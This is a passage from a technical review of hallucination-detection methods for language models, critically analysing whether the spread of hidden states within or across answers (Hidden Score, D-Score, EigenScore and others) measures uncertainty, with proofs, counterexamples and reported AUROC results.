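Equal AUROCs are much weaker evidence that the scores measure the same thing, because two scores can have the same AUROC and still rank individual answers differently. Suppose there are two wrong answers, A and B, and two correct ones, C and D. One score ranks them A, C, B, D from highest to lowest, and another ranks them B, C, A, D. Both have an AUROC of 0.75, but the first wrongly ranks C above B, while the second wrongly ranks C above A.

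Even if the scores did rank most questions alike, that might be because all of them are lowest when the ten samples are identical and higher when the samples vary. If most of the signal lies in that contrast, any reasonable measure of variation will do about equally well, whether or not it tracks meaning. Word overlap fits this explanation, since it responds only to wording but came within a percentage point of semantic entropy in Li and colleagues' test.

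The vision-language results suggest that vector lengths are another source of noise in EigenScore. Hoche and colleagues (2025) also tested a version based on cosines, which ignores vector length. Its average AUROC was 0.746, compared with 0.716 for the usual version, closing most of the gap to semantic entropy. This fits the ideal case, where the eigenvalues equal the group sizes only if every vector has length 1.

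In another experiment, Lau and colleagues tested whether the hidden states add information beyond the text of the answers. After a model had answered questions about images, they kept its answers fixed, removed the images and recomputed the scores. Semantic entropy became worse at detecting errors, because the probabilities of the answers depend on the image. EigenScore's performance hardly changed, so its signal must have come mostly from differences between the answer texts, which the hidden states were used to compare.

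## Spread within a single answer

Hidden Score and D-Score need only one text, so they take much less compute than methods that sample ten answers. But the earlier reasons for reading spread as uncertainty don't apply to them, because the tokens of a text are not repeated draws from one distribution.

Ten identical answers about the capital of France had no spread between them, but the token vectors within each answer still pointed in different directions. The spread within a text depends on what the text contains, unlike entropy over answers, which depends on what else the model might have written.

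The Gaussian argument also doesn't show that spread within a single answer tracks uncertainty. If we assume that the token vectors in a text follow a Gaussian distribution, the log-determinant of their covariance matrix gives the entropy of a token vector picked at random from that text. This entropy measures how varied the tokens are, so it could be high for a text with a varied vocabulary even if the model was certain of every word.

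The rule for volumes from the section on Gaussian entropy shows what Hidden Score measures instead. Let $d_t$ be the distance from the vector of token $t$ to the span of the vectors before it, with $d_1$ as the length of the first vector. The squared volume is the product of the squared distances, so

$$\text{Hidden Score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log d_t^2$$

Each token adds to the score according to how far its vector is from combinations of the earlier vectors. Attention can't use later tokens, so a false word doesn't change the contributions of the tokens before it. If a false word in a 200-token text doubles its own vector's distance from combinations of the earlier ones, the score rises by only log 4 / 200, or about 0.007. An error therefore changes the score much only if it also affects many later tokens.

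### Sensitivity to false content

Sriramanan and colleagues give a different reason for expecting Hidden Score to work. Their argument has four steps:

1. The model has learned the relevant fact.
2. It therefore processes a text that contradicts the fact differently from a text that agrees with it.
3. The difference appears in the hidden states.
4. The difference makes the log-determinant larger.

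They support the first step by pointing out that when a model answers the same prompt several times, some of the answers often avoid the hallucination, so the model can produce the true version, even if less often. For the third step, they say that the singular values capture how the vectors of different tokens interact.

They give no argument for the fourth step. If a model is sensitive to false content, true and false texts should produce different hidden states, but the hidden states from either kind of text could have the larger volume, so the choice to flag high scores is empirical.

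The first step also requires the model to have learned the relevant fact, whereas the spread across answers that EigenScore measures is supposed to result from missing knowledge. If a model makes up a birth year for an obscure person, its samples will probably vary, but it has learned nothing that contradicts the made-up year. If a text claims that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the conflict may affect the hidden states of a model that has learned the correct answer, even though its own samples would all say Canberra. The two kinds of spread should therefore detect different errors, and evidence that one works is not evidence that the other does.

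### Conflict directions

*D-Score* (2026) tries to explain why false content should increase the spread. Its score counts the singular values of the token matrix that are within a factor $\tau$ of the largest:

$$D_\tau(H) = \#\{\,i : \sigma_i \ge \sigma_1/\tau\,\}$$

If the singular values are 10, 6, 3 and 1, and $\tau = 4$, the cut-off is 2.5 and the score is 3. Doubling every vector doubles both the singular values and the cut-off, so the score stays the same.

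The explanation is that a well-supported text produces coherent hidden states, concentrated in a few directions. When a text conflicts with something the model has learned, the hidden states may also carry counter-evidence, doubt or a correction. If these signals use separate directions, the count of directions rises.

Proposition 1 makes this precise. It splits the token matrix into a coherent part $S$ and a conflict part $C$, and assumes that

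- the singular directions of $C$ are orthogonal to those of $S$
- the largest singular value of $C$ is no greater than that of $S$
- at least $q$ singular values of $C$ reach the cut-off $\sigma_1(S)/\tau$.

It concludes that

$$D_\tau(S+C) \ge D_\tau(S) + q$$

To prove it, write $S = U_S\Sigma_S V_S^\top$ and $C = U_C\Sigma_C V_C^\top$. The columns of the $U$ matrices are directions in the space of hidden states, and the columns of the $V$ matrices are patterns across the tokens. If $U_S$ is orthogonal to $U_C$, and $V_S$ to $V_C$, then

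$$S + C = \begin{pmatrix} U_S & U_C \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\Sigma_S & 0\\ 0 & \Sigma_C\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} V_S & V_C \end{pmatrix}^\top$$

is already a singular value decomposition. The singular values of the sum are those of $S$ together with those of $C$. The largest is still $\sigma_1(S)$, so the cut-off doesn't move. Every direction that counted before still counts, and $C$ adds at least $q$ more.

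The orthogonality assumption is much stronger than it looks, because the proof requires it in both hidden-state space and token space. A signal of falsehood could plausibly use different hidden-state directions from ordinary content, but orthogonality across tokens is much less plausible. If the conflict appears only at the false word, this condition forces $S$ to be zero there, so the model would have no ordinary representation of that word. More generally, if the token vectors in $S$ are linearly independent, $S$ spans the whole token space and $C$ must be zero. This is probably the usual case, since a text's Hidden Score is finite only if its token vectors are linearly independent.

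Without orthogonality across tokens, a conflict can lower the D-Score. Take two tokens with vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0), and let $\tau = 2$. The singular values are 1 and 0.5, so the D-Score is 2. Now add a conflict signal of (0, 0, 1) to the first token, in a direction where both vectors were zero. The largest singular value rises to 1.41, which raises the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.71. The second singular value is still 0.5, which is now below the cut-off, so the D-Score falls to 1.

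Hidden Score doesn't have this problem. If $S$ and $C$ are orthogonal only in the space of hidden states, the Gram matrix is $S^\top S + C^\top C$. Adding $C^\top C$ can't lower any eigenvalue, so the log-determinant can't fall. In the example, the average log-eigenvalue rises from −0.69 to −0.35. The conflict argument therefore supports Hidden Score better than it supports D-Score.

The researchers call exact orthogonality an idealisation and suggest that the effect may hold statistically. In the statistical version, however, they assume that most true texts score at or below one value and most false texts score at or above a higher one, then show that a threshold between the two values misclassifies few texts. They therefore assume the pattern that the conflict argument was meant to explain.

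The conflict must also be strong enough to reach the cut-off, which is harder in a long text. If each of 100 tokens has a component of length 1 along a shared direction, the largest singular value is at least 10, and a conflict signal of length 1 at a single token can't count unless $\tau$ is at least 10. With 400 tokens, $\tau$ would have to be at least 20.

Even if both conditions hold, the proposition only compares the same text with and without a conflict. Real true and false texts contain different words, so $S$ also differs between them, and this difference could easily be larger than the effect of $C$.

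Finally, the model has to contain information indicating that the claim is probably wrong. *D-Score* defines a "model-internal hallucination" as an unsupported claim that an ideal probe, with access to everything inside the model, would judge unlikely to be true. The researchers say their method is meant for these errors and may miss those for which the model lacks the relevant information.

### Results on annotated passages

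Both papers tested their scores on FAVA-Annotation, a set of passages written by language models in which people marked the errors. The table gives the AUROCs and includes a third measure from Sriramanan and colleagues, the Attention Score. This is the average logarithm of each token's attention to itself, so it doesn't measure the spread of hidden states.

| Model | Hidden Score | D-Score | Attention Score |
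|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

Hidden Score is only slightly better than guessing. The printed percentages imply that the test used 334 passages, half of them with errors. With that sample, each AUROC has a margin of error of about 0.06. The results also use the best layer for each model, and choosing a layer on the test data tends to inflate a score.

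D-Score does better on all three models. In *D-Score*'s tests on RAGTruth, where the models summarised news articles and people marked unsupported statements, the measure also beat Hidden Score, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.62 against 0.52 to 0.55. But the paper's comparison on FAVA-Annotation omits the Attention Score, which has the highest AUROC there for every model. The paper also acknowledges that long or complex texts could produce a high D-Score without any conflict.

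The researchers tested the conflict argument more directly by asking each model whether the passages contained hallucinations and keeping only the hallucinations it flagged. If D-Score responds to errors that the model can detect, it should work better on this subset. For Llama-3-8B, D-Score's AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.73. The researchers take this as proof that many of D-Score's mistakes on the full dataset come from errors the model can't detect.

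The results for the other two models support this conclusion less strongly. D-Score rose from 0.64 to 0.65 for Vicuna-7B and stayed at 0.63 for Llama-2-7B. The subset for Llama-3-8B contains only 118 passages, too few to include all 167 correct ones, so the researchers probably drew equal numbers of correct and flagged passages. If so, there are 59 of each, and the margin of error is about 0.09, which is larger than the rise for Llama-3-8B.

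These numbers also give a rough AUROC for the hallucinations that Llama-3-8B didn't flag. The AUROC for all the hallucinations is the average of the AUROCs for the flagged and unflagged ones, weighted by how many there are of each. If the model flagged 59 of the 167, the remaining 108 must have an AUROC of about 0.64. D-Score would then detect unflagged errors almost as well as it detects errors in general. The model may recognise some errors internally without reporting them, or D-Score may respond to some other feature of the passages, in which case it matters little whether the model recognises the errors.

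### Passages with inserted errors

Passages with and without errors can differ in topic, vocabulary and length, and any of these could affect the scores. Sriramanan and colleagues also used a dataset that controls for most of these differences by pairing each correct passage with a version into which a language model inserted errors. The prompt included reference material, so a model could detect an error by comparing the passage with it, even if it had never learned the fact.

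On 500 of these passages, Hidden Score had an AUROC of 0.51 with Llama-2-7B, which is no better than guessing. Windowed entropy, a measure based on output probabilities, reached 0.77. It averages the entropy of the next-token probabilities over short stretches of text and takes the highest average, so a long correct passage doesn't hide a short burst of uncertainty.

As the researchers note, inserting errors changes how probable the sequence of words is, so windowed entropy may have succeeded partly by detecting the edits rather than the falsehoods. Hidden Score's failure is more informative, because if false content reliably increased the volume, the increase should be easy to see when a blatant error is inserted into an otherwise identical passage.

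AUROC could hide a real effect here because it compares every edited passage with every correct one, including passages on different subjects. If editing raised every passage's score by 0.01, and the scores of different passages had a standard deviation of 0.1, every edited passage would score higher than its own correct version, but the AUROC would be only about 0.53. Counting how often an edited passage scores higher than its correct version would be a better test of the conflict argument. The AUROC of 0.51 is the relevant result for a practical detector, which has no correct version to compare with.

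### The writer's indecision and the reader's knowledge

In teacher forcing, a model reads a text that another model may have written. Sriramanan and colleagues used Llama-2-7B this way to compute Hidden Score for summaries that five models wrote for the RAGTruth dataset. The text counts in the table below are inferred from the printed percentages, and the margins of error are approximate.

| Writer | Texts | AUROC | Margin of error |
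|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 442 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Llama-2-13B | 290 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Llama-2-70B | 202 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| Mistral-7B | 386 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4 | 54 | 0.62 | 0.15 |

With Llama-2-7B, Hidden Score has an AUROC of 0.54 on the model's own text and 0.62 on GPT-4's. The gap could easily be due to chance, because only 27 of GPT-4's summaries contained errors. The result for Llama-2-13B is more reliable and supports the same conclusion. Llama-2-7B didn't choose the words in another model's text, so a signal there can't come from its indecision while writing. If indecision were the main source of the signal, Hidden Score should work best on the model's own text, and there is no sign that it does.

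A defender of Hidden Score could reasonably reply that a reader can recognise a false statement without having written it, especially for RAGTruth, where the reader has the source article in its prompt. A signal of that recognition would be useful because it could reveal errors that the writer made with full confidence.

But the reply changes what the score means. A model that correctly classifies "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as false has good evidence for Canberra, and the better that evidence, the stronger the conflict should be. A large spread would then reflect confidence that the text is wrong rather than uncertainty about the capital. A model with no information about which city is the capital would be uncertain but would produce no conflict.

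### Can one answer reveal uncertainty?

Besides their method based on repeated sampling, Wang and colleagues tried to detect hallucinations from a single answer. They took the hidden states of Llama-2-7B from three consecutive layers, computed the effective rank of the three vectors, and averaged the result over all such groups of layers. The average was about 1.9 out of a possible 3 for almost every response. Its AUROC for detecting hallucinations was about 0.57, which they describe as barely better than chance.

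They explain the failure with the split between aleatoric and epistemic variance from the section on sampled answers. They argue that random sampling of tokens adds so much variance to the hidden states that it hides the variance from missing knowledge. The argument compares a lower bound on aleatoric variance with an upper bound on epistemic variance. Leaving out small correction terms, the bounds are

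$$\mathbb{E}_\theta[\mathrm{Var}(h_t\mid\theta)] \ge \mathbb{E}\big[\|J_y\|_F^2\,\mathrm{Var}(y_t\mid h_{t-1})\big]$$

$$\mathrm{Var}_\theta(\mathbb{E}[h_t\mid\theta]) \le \|G_t\|_F^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_\theta)$$

In the first bound, $\mathrm{Var}(y_t\mid h_{t-1})$ is the randomness of the next token, and $J_y$ measures how strongly the hidden state responds to that token. In the second, $\Sigma_\theta$ describes how much the parameters could vary and still fit the training data, and $G_t$ measures how strongly the average hidden state responds to those parameter changes.

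The comparison depends on two assumptions. The first, a "peaked parameter posterior", is that the training data leave little room for the parameters to vary, so $\Sigma_\theta$ is small. The second, "representational expansion", is that the layers amplify small differences in their input, so $J_y$ is large. Wang and colleagues call these tendencies rather than laws, and conclude only that aleatoric variance "may dominate" epistemic variance.

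Even this cautious conclusion depends on numbers that they don't provide. The trace of $\Sigma_\theta$ is the sum of the variances of all the parameters, so it can be large even if each variance is tiny. With 7 billion parameters and a variance of one millionth each, the trace is 7,000. They also note that residual connections and normalisation limit how much the layers can amplify differences. The first bound could therefore be smaller than the second.

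The argument also concerns a different kind of variance from the one Hidden Score measures. It is about how much the hidden state at position $t$ would change between runs or between sets of parameters, whereas Hidden Score measures how the vectors at different positions differ within one run. Once the text and the parameters are fixed, the hidden states are fixed too, and no sampling noise remains. So the argument helps explain why one answer reveals little about the range of answers a model might give, but one text's hidden states could still contain other evidence of an error, such as a recognised conflict.

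### When a small spread marks an error

Some researchers read the spread within an answer in the opposite direction. Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *D2HScore*, treat a small spread as a sign of hallucination. For each layer, they measure the average distance of the token vectors from their mean:

$$\text{dispersion} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|h_t - \bar h\|$$

They then average this over the layers. They argue that the vectors of a faithful answer are diverse because each token adds new information, while those of a hallucinated answer cluster tightly. With Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, low dispersion detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.74. A detector that flagged high dispersion instead would have scored 0.26.

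This doesn't directly contradict the results for Hidden Score, because the two measures can disagree about the same texts. Suppose the token vectors of one text have a variance of 4 along one direction and 0.01 along another, while those of a second text have a variance of 1 along both. The first text has the larger dispersion, but its log-determinant is −3.2, compared with 0 for the second. The results also come from different tasks, one involving worked solutions to mathematics problems and the other factual passages. A wrong solution could have a small dispersion simply because it repeats itself.

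Still, the two explanations disagree about whether false content adds directions or removes them. Both sound plausible, and neither set of researchers predicted the sign of the effect from independent evidence about how models process false statements. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence that a large spread means uncertainty, since a similar explanation was available for the opposite result.

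The interpretation is unsettled even within one paper, *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It studied reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, using questions about the technical specifications of the internet. One of the detectors tested was a version of Hidden Score with a centred covariance matrix. The appendix describes high scores as a sign of complete and reliable internal representations, and low scores as a possible sign of hallucination. But the results table describes sparse spectra, in which a few directions dominate, as this detector's sign of factual coherence, which suggests the opposite reading.

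The data support neither reading. The hidden-state score had an AUROC of 0.50 ± 0.05, which is chance level, while semantic entropy reached 0.85 on the same task. At that accuracy the hidden-state score has no practical value, even though it took minutes to compute and semantic entropy took days.

### Spread across layers

Another option is to follow one token through the layers and measure how much its vector changes. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models*, assume that uncertainty shows up as spread across layers. For each token, they compute the log-determinant of the regularised covariance matrix of its vectors from all the layers. They also compute the circular variance, which ignores length:

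$$c = 1 - \Big\|\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\hat h^{\,l}\Big\|$$

Here $\hat h^{\,l}$ is the token's vector at layer $l$, scaled to length 1. The circular variance is 0 if the vectors all point the same way. For two vectors, it is 0.29 if they are at a right angle and 1 if they point in opposite directions.

Their detector combines these two measures with the entropy of the next-token probabilities and a compressed version of the hidden states. It feeds the values for every token, in order, into a small classifier trained on labelled answers. The classifier can learn whether a large spread indicates an error, and this relationship can vary with the token's position or the other measures, so the detector's success doesn't show that more spread means more uncertainty.

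The contribution of each part was measured with Ministral-8B, by training the classifier on different sets of inputs. The table shows the average AUROCs.

| Inputs to the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The two measures of spread | 0.71 |
| The two measures of spread and entropy | 0.76 |
| Hidden states | 0.75 |
| All of these, with compressed hidden states | 0.78 |

The two measures of spread are informative on their own, since a classifier given only them reaches 0.71. They also seem to help on new kinds of questions. When the researchers trained the classifier on one dataset and tested it on another, the version with spread and entropy averaged 0.61, while the version with hidden states fell to 0.49. Some of this advantage may come from entropy, because the researchers didn't run the transfer test with spread alone.

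The study also shows that when a detector fixes the direction in advance, that direction can be wrong for some models. One of its comparison methods, CoE-R, relies on the assumption that the hidden states of correct answers move further from layer to layer. On the science questions of the SciQ dataset, it had an AUROC of 0.65 with Llama-3.2-3B and 0.32 with Llama-3.1-8B. The second value is far enough below 0.5 to show that the pattern reversed, even though the two models belong to the same family and were tested on the same dataset. Ding and colleagues make a similar assumption in a second score, which treats small changes across layers as a sign of error. That score had an AUROC of 0.76 on GSM8K, but the result may not hold for other models.

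### A shift in position

False statements could also change the hidden states without changing their spread. The hidden states for true answers might form one cloud of points, and those for false answers another cloud of the same size and shape in a different place. A classifier could then separate the two clouds by position, but any measure of spread would give the same value for both.

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found evidence for such a shift. They took pairs of factual and hallucinated examples from three datasets, ran them through three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and kept the last token's hidden state for each. They then computed the difference between the two class averages:

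$$\delta = \mu_{\text{hallucinated}} - \mu_{\text{factual}}$$

A hidden state's position along this single direction detected hallucinations with an average AUROC of 0.83, although the direction accounts for less than 3% of the total variance. The class averages lie 1.2 to 1.6 standard deviations apart along it. If both classes were Gaussian with equal variance, this gap would give an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.87, which is consistent with the measured average.

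When the researchers removed the direction $\delta$ from the hidden states, detection fell to an AUROC of 0.50. This result follows almost automatically from their method, so it doesn't show that the shift carries the whole signal. Their decomposition uses logistic regression, a classifier that assigns a weight to each coordinate and adds up the results. Removing $\delta$ makes the two class averages identical, and the best weights are then all zero. The AUROC on new examples would be close to 0.5 even if one class were spread ten times as widely as the other. To test whether spread matters once the shift is gone, the researchers would need a classifier that can use differences in variance.

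Their result with linear discriminant analysis is better evidence. This method finds the best direction for separating two classes, assuming that both have the same covariance matrix, so it makes no use of any difference in spread. A version designed for small samples reached an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.95 for their best single-layer classifier, a regularised logistic regression. So nearly all the available signal in this setting can come from the difference between the class averages, as long as the classifier gives less weight to noisy directions.

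The finding concerns one vector per text, so it doesn't directly test Hidden Score, which compares the tokens within a text. But it suggests why Hidden Score might miss information that the hidden states contain. Suppose falsehood adds the same vector to every token vector in a text. The differences between the token vectors stay the same, so the volume can change only through $r$, the distance from the origin to the flat that contains the vectors. In a text of 100 tokens, doubling $r$ raises Hidden Score by only 0.014. If the shift reduced $r$, the score would fall.

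A detector based on the shift needs labelled examples to find the direction, and Lee and colleagues report that the directions from different datasets are orthogonal. The shift may therefore reflect the kind of false answer in each dataset rather than falsehood in general. They restrict their conclusions to paired examples, and a model's own free-form answers may behave differently.

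## Rare tokens and hard-to-predict text

A text about an obscure chemist is likely to contain unusual names, numbers and word pieces. If unusual tokens have unusual hidden states, the text's token vectors will span a large volume whether or not its claims are true. Language models also make more mistakes about obscure subjects. So Hidden Score could be higher on average for false texts even if the model's uncertainty did not affect the score.

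### How an unusual token adds volume

A token enters the model as a fixed vector called its embedding. Each layer adds to this vector, so the hidden state can keep a lot of information about which token it belongs to. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) describes stored hidden states as a functionally lossless copy of the user's input. But this information can have little effect on the geometry of the hidden states. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) found that from the eighth layer on, hidden states became harder to match to their tokens' embeddings, so any effect of token identity may be weaker in deep layers.

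An illustrative example shows how the effect would work. Suppose three common tokens have vectors of length 1, and each pair has a cosine of 0.5. Now replace the third token with a more distinct one, whose cosine with each of the others is 0.3:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\longrightarrow\quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0.3 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

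| Three tokens | Determinant | Average log-eigenvalue | Matrix entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All common | 0.50 | −0.23 | 0.87 |
| Third token more distinct | 0.66 | −0.14 | 0.96 |
| Third token more distinct and 20% longer | 0.95 | −0.02 | 0.95 |

The more distinct direction raises both measures. The extra length raises only the log-determinant.

Small changes like this can add up over a text. The replacement increases the third vector's squared distance from the span of the other two by 32%. If a tenth of the tokens in a long text changed in the same way, and the other distances stayed the same, Hidden Score would rise by 0.1 × log 1.32, or about 0.028. That is four times the effect calculated earlier for doubling one false word's distance in a 200-token text.

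### Word frequency and the shape of the vectors

The classic evidence comes from BERT, an older model that reads a whole sentence at once and was not built to generate text. In *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) trained simple classifiers to recognise a word from its vector. Each classifier saw one example of each of 1,000 words, then chose among them. Rare words were much easier to identify. The error rate was 3% for words that occurred between 100 and 1,000 times in BERT's training data, and 40% for words that occurred more than 10 million times.

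Zhou and colleagues also found that the vectors of common words vary more from sentence to sentence. They took ten occurrences of each word and measured the radius of the smallest sphere containing all ten vectors. The correlation between this radius and the logarithm of the word's frequency was 0.63. The radius measures how one word varies across ten sentences, while Hidden Score compares different words in one text, so common words need not produce more spread in Hidden Score. Both results make sense if a rare word's vector depends mostly on the word and a common word's vector depends mostly on its context.

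Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, measured this balance in BERT, a related model called RoBERTa, and GPT-2. For each token, they split the average squared length of its vectors into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2}_{\text{squared length}} = \underbrace{\|\mathbb{E}\,x\|^2}_{\text{same in every context}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\|x-\mathbb{E}\,x\|^2}_{\text{varies with context}}$$

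In the sixth layer of BERT, the vectors for "once" and "winked" have nearly the same squared length, 494 and 486. The part that varies with context is 254 for "once" but only 81 for "winked", and the rest is fixed for each word. Across the vocabulary, more frequent tokens have a smaller fixed part and a larger variable part, while the total hardly changes. Rare tokens in BERT therefore have more distinctive vectors that are about as long as those of common tokens.

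The cosines in the example above come from these numbers. If context added the same vector to every token in a text, and the fixed parts of different tokens were perpendicular, the cosine would be about 0.5 between two tokens like "once" and about 0.3 between "once" and "winked". Real hidden states don't fit these assumptions exactly, and the pattern is weaker in GPT-2, the only one of the three models designed to generate text. In all three, differences between tokens also account for a smaller share of the variance in deeper layers.

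Evidence about vector length in newer models is mixed, and most of it concerns embeddings instead of hidden states:

- *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) found a rank correlation of −0.63 between a token's frequency and the variance of its embedding's coordinates. Rare tokens therefore probably start with longer vectors, although the model's normalisation step evens out the lengths.
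- *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) examined OLMo-1B early in training. When the model had separate input and output embeddings, the input embeddings had similar lengths at all frequencies. The output embeddings became longer with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences, and shorter after that.
- Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, followed input embeddings through training in the Pythia and SmolLM2 models. Rarer tokens moved around more, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log-frequency and the average distance from the token's mean position. But movement during training is not the same as spread within a text.

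For hidden states themselves, *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) found that long vectors tend to mark steps that involve a lot of reasoning. A volume-based score may therefore rise with the amount of reasoning in a text, quite apart from rarity or truth. (Another distortion comes from a few tokens, especially the first, whose extremely long vectors point in nearly the same direction, as *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (2025) reports.)

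Rare tokens plausibly add volume because their vectors point in unusual directions, but there is only weak evidence that they add volume because their vectors are longer.

### Predictability and intrinsic dimension

A text can be hard to predict even if all its tokens are common, as in "the cat sat on the government". The usual measure of how hard a token is to predict is surprisal, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to it. A token with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, and one with probability 0.01 has 4.6. The average surprisal over a text is the model's next-token loss on that text, and its exponential is the perplexity.

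Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, compared each text's average surprisal with the geometry of its token vectors. They used the first 1,024 tokens of each of 2,244 texts and four models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and OPT 6.7B). In all four models, texts with higher surprisal had a higher intrinsic dimension, and the correlation appeared from the early layers on.

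Intrinsic dimension, unlike a log-determinant, describes how quickly a point gains neighbours as the search radius grows. Doubling the radius roughly doubles the number of neighbours if the points lie along a line, and quadruples it if they fill a plane. The researchers estimate the dimension from the ratio between the distances to nearer and farther neighbours. Doubling the length of every vector leaves these ratios unchanged but raises Hidden Score by log 4. Points along a curve that twists through many directions can also span a large volume, even though their intrinsic dimension is only 1. The result therefore makes it more likely that Hidden Score rises with surprisal, but does not establish that it does.

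A control experiment with shuffled text helps separate predictability from frequency. Viswanathan and colleagues cut texts into blocks, which were single tokens at the strongest setting, and put the blocks in random order. Shuffling leaves token frequencies unchanged but makes the text much harder to predict. The intrinsic dimension rose, especially in the early to middle layers, where it peaks. Rare tokens can't explain this rise, and neither can false claims, because fully shuffled text makes hardly any claims.

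The researchers also try to explain why intrinsic dimension should track uncertainty. A linear step turns the last layer's hidden states into logits, the scores from which the model computes its next-token probabilities with a function called softmax. They suggest that a connection between the dimension of the logits and the entropy of the probabilities is a fundamental property of softmax. In their simplified example, every possible probability distribution over $D$ tokens is equally likely, and the average entropy is

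$$\frac12+\frac13+\cdots+\frac1D \approx \log D - 0.42$$

Assuming that all distributions are equally likely, the average entropy is 1.93 nats for 10 tokens and 4.19 for 100. But that assumption may not hold, and doubling every logit concentrates the probabilities without changing the intrinsic dimension. With two tokens and logits of 1 and 0, doubling lowers the entropy from 0.58 to 0.37 nats. Softmax alone therefore doesn't guarantee that intrinsic dimension and entropy are connected. In Llama, the measured correlation between the dimension of the logits and the average entropy is 0.6, which is substantial, but the researchers acknowledge that there is no general proof yet.

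The relationship reverses when the vectors come from different texts. In *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) took one final-layer vector from each of 100,000 passages of 512 tokens and grouped the passages by perplexity. The average cosine distance between vectors was larger in the groups that were easier to predict. In a second experiment, vectors were more widely spread for sets of exam questions that the model answered correctly than for sets it got wrong. A model that understands its input better probably draws finer distinctions between texts.

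The two studies compare different vectors, so this result is consistent with the correlation within a text. But it rules out a general principle that more spread means more uncertainty. Anyone who uses a spread score has to explain why more spread should mean more uncertainty, or less, for the particular set of vectors it measures.

### Why rarity and error go together

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2023) introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, and used Wikipedia page views to measure how popular each question's subject was. Models answered questions about popular subjects much more accurately than questions about obscure ones, and larger models improved mainly on the popular subjects. The likely reason is that the training data contains few statements about an obscure person, so a model has less chance to learn them.

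Rare tokens can also hurt performance on tasks that don't depend on knowing facts. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) tested how well Pythia and Llama models learn a task from examples in the prompt. Performance fell as the tokens became rarer. For the Llama models, it dropped sharply where a block of additional rare, mostly non-English tokens begins in the vocabulary.

Errors are also associated with hard-to-predict text, at least at the start of a mistake. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) tested whether entropy and perplexity could identify individual hallucinated tokens. Their AUROC was close to 0.8 for the first token of a hallucinated span, but only slightly above 0.5 for later ones. Once a model has written the wrong first name, for example, a matching surname may be easy to predict.

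### Three explanations for the same correlation

Suppose a spread score is higher for false statements. At least three causal explanations could account for this:

- **Confounding:** Rare subjects cause errors because the model knows little about them, and they separately raise the spread because their tokens are unusual. Missing knowledge has no effect on the spread.
- **Missing knowledge:** Rare subjects leave gaps in what the model knows, and these gaps cause both the errors and the spread. The score then measures what its proponents say it does.
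- **Surprise:** Unpredictable text raises the spread whether it is true or false. The score detects errors only to the extent that false text is harder to predict.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how well a score could do through confounding alone. Suppose half of all texts are about rare subjects, and 60% of these are false, compared with 20% of the others. The score is high for 70% of the texts about rare subjects and 30% of the rest, regardless of whether they are true, so the AUROC within each group is 0.5. But three quarters of the false texts are about rare subjects, compared with a third of the true ones, so 60% of the false texts and 43% of the true texts get a high score. The overall AUROC is 0.58, about the same as Hidden Score's result on FAVA-Annotation. That result is low enough that confounding alone could have produced it, though this example doesn't show that it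 did.

Some evidence suggests that the signals hallucination detectors pick up come from missing knowledge. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguished hallucinations that draw on what a model has learned about the subject from those that do not. The detectors it tested were significantly better at catching the second kind, and it concluded that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true. However, the finding applies to information in hidden states generally, which a detector can use without measuring spread.

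The explanations also apply differently to spread within an answer and spread across answers. A rare name can add volume within an answer even if the model is certain of it. Across answers, rarity can raise EigenScore substantially only if the samples differ, and they most likely differ because the model lacks the knowledge. A name with several accepted spellings is an exception, since the samples can differ even when the model knows the name. Rare tokens are therefore a much more serious problem for Hidden Score and D-Score than for EigenScore.

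### Tests that could separate them

One useful test would separate the rarity of the tokens from the popularity of the subject. "Schwarzenegger" is an unusual string of letters, but language models can answer many questions about him. They probably can't answer any about a small-town mayor called John Smith, even though his name is common. The spread should be larger for true statements about Schwarzenegger if unusual tokens cause it, and larger for true statements about the mayor if missing knowledge does.

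Researchers could also match true and false statements on token frequency, and then on the probability the model gives each token. The table shows the AUROC each explanation predicts.

| Cause of the spread | Matched on token frequency | Also matched on next-token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual tokens (confounding) | About 0.5 | About 0.5 |
| Missing knowledge | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 only if the spread reveals uncertainty that the probabilities miss |
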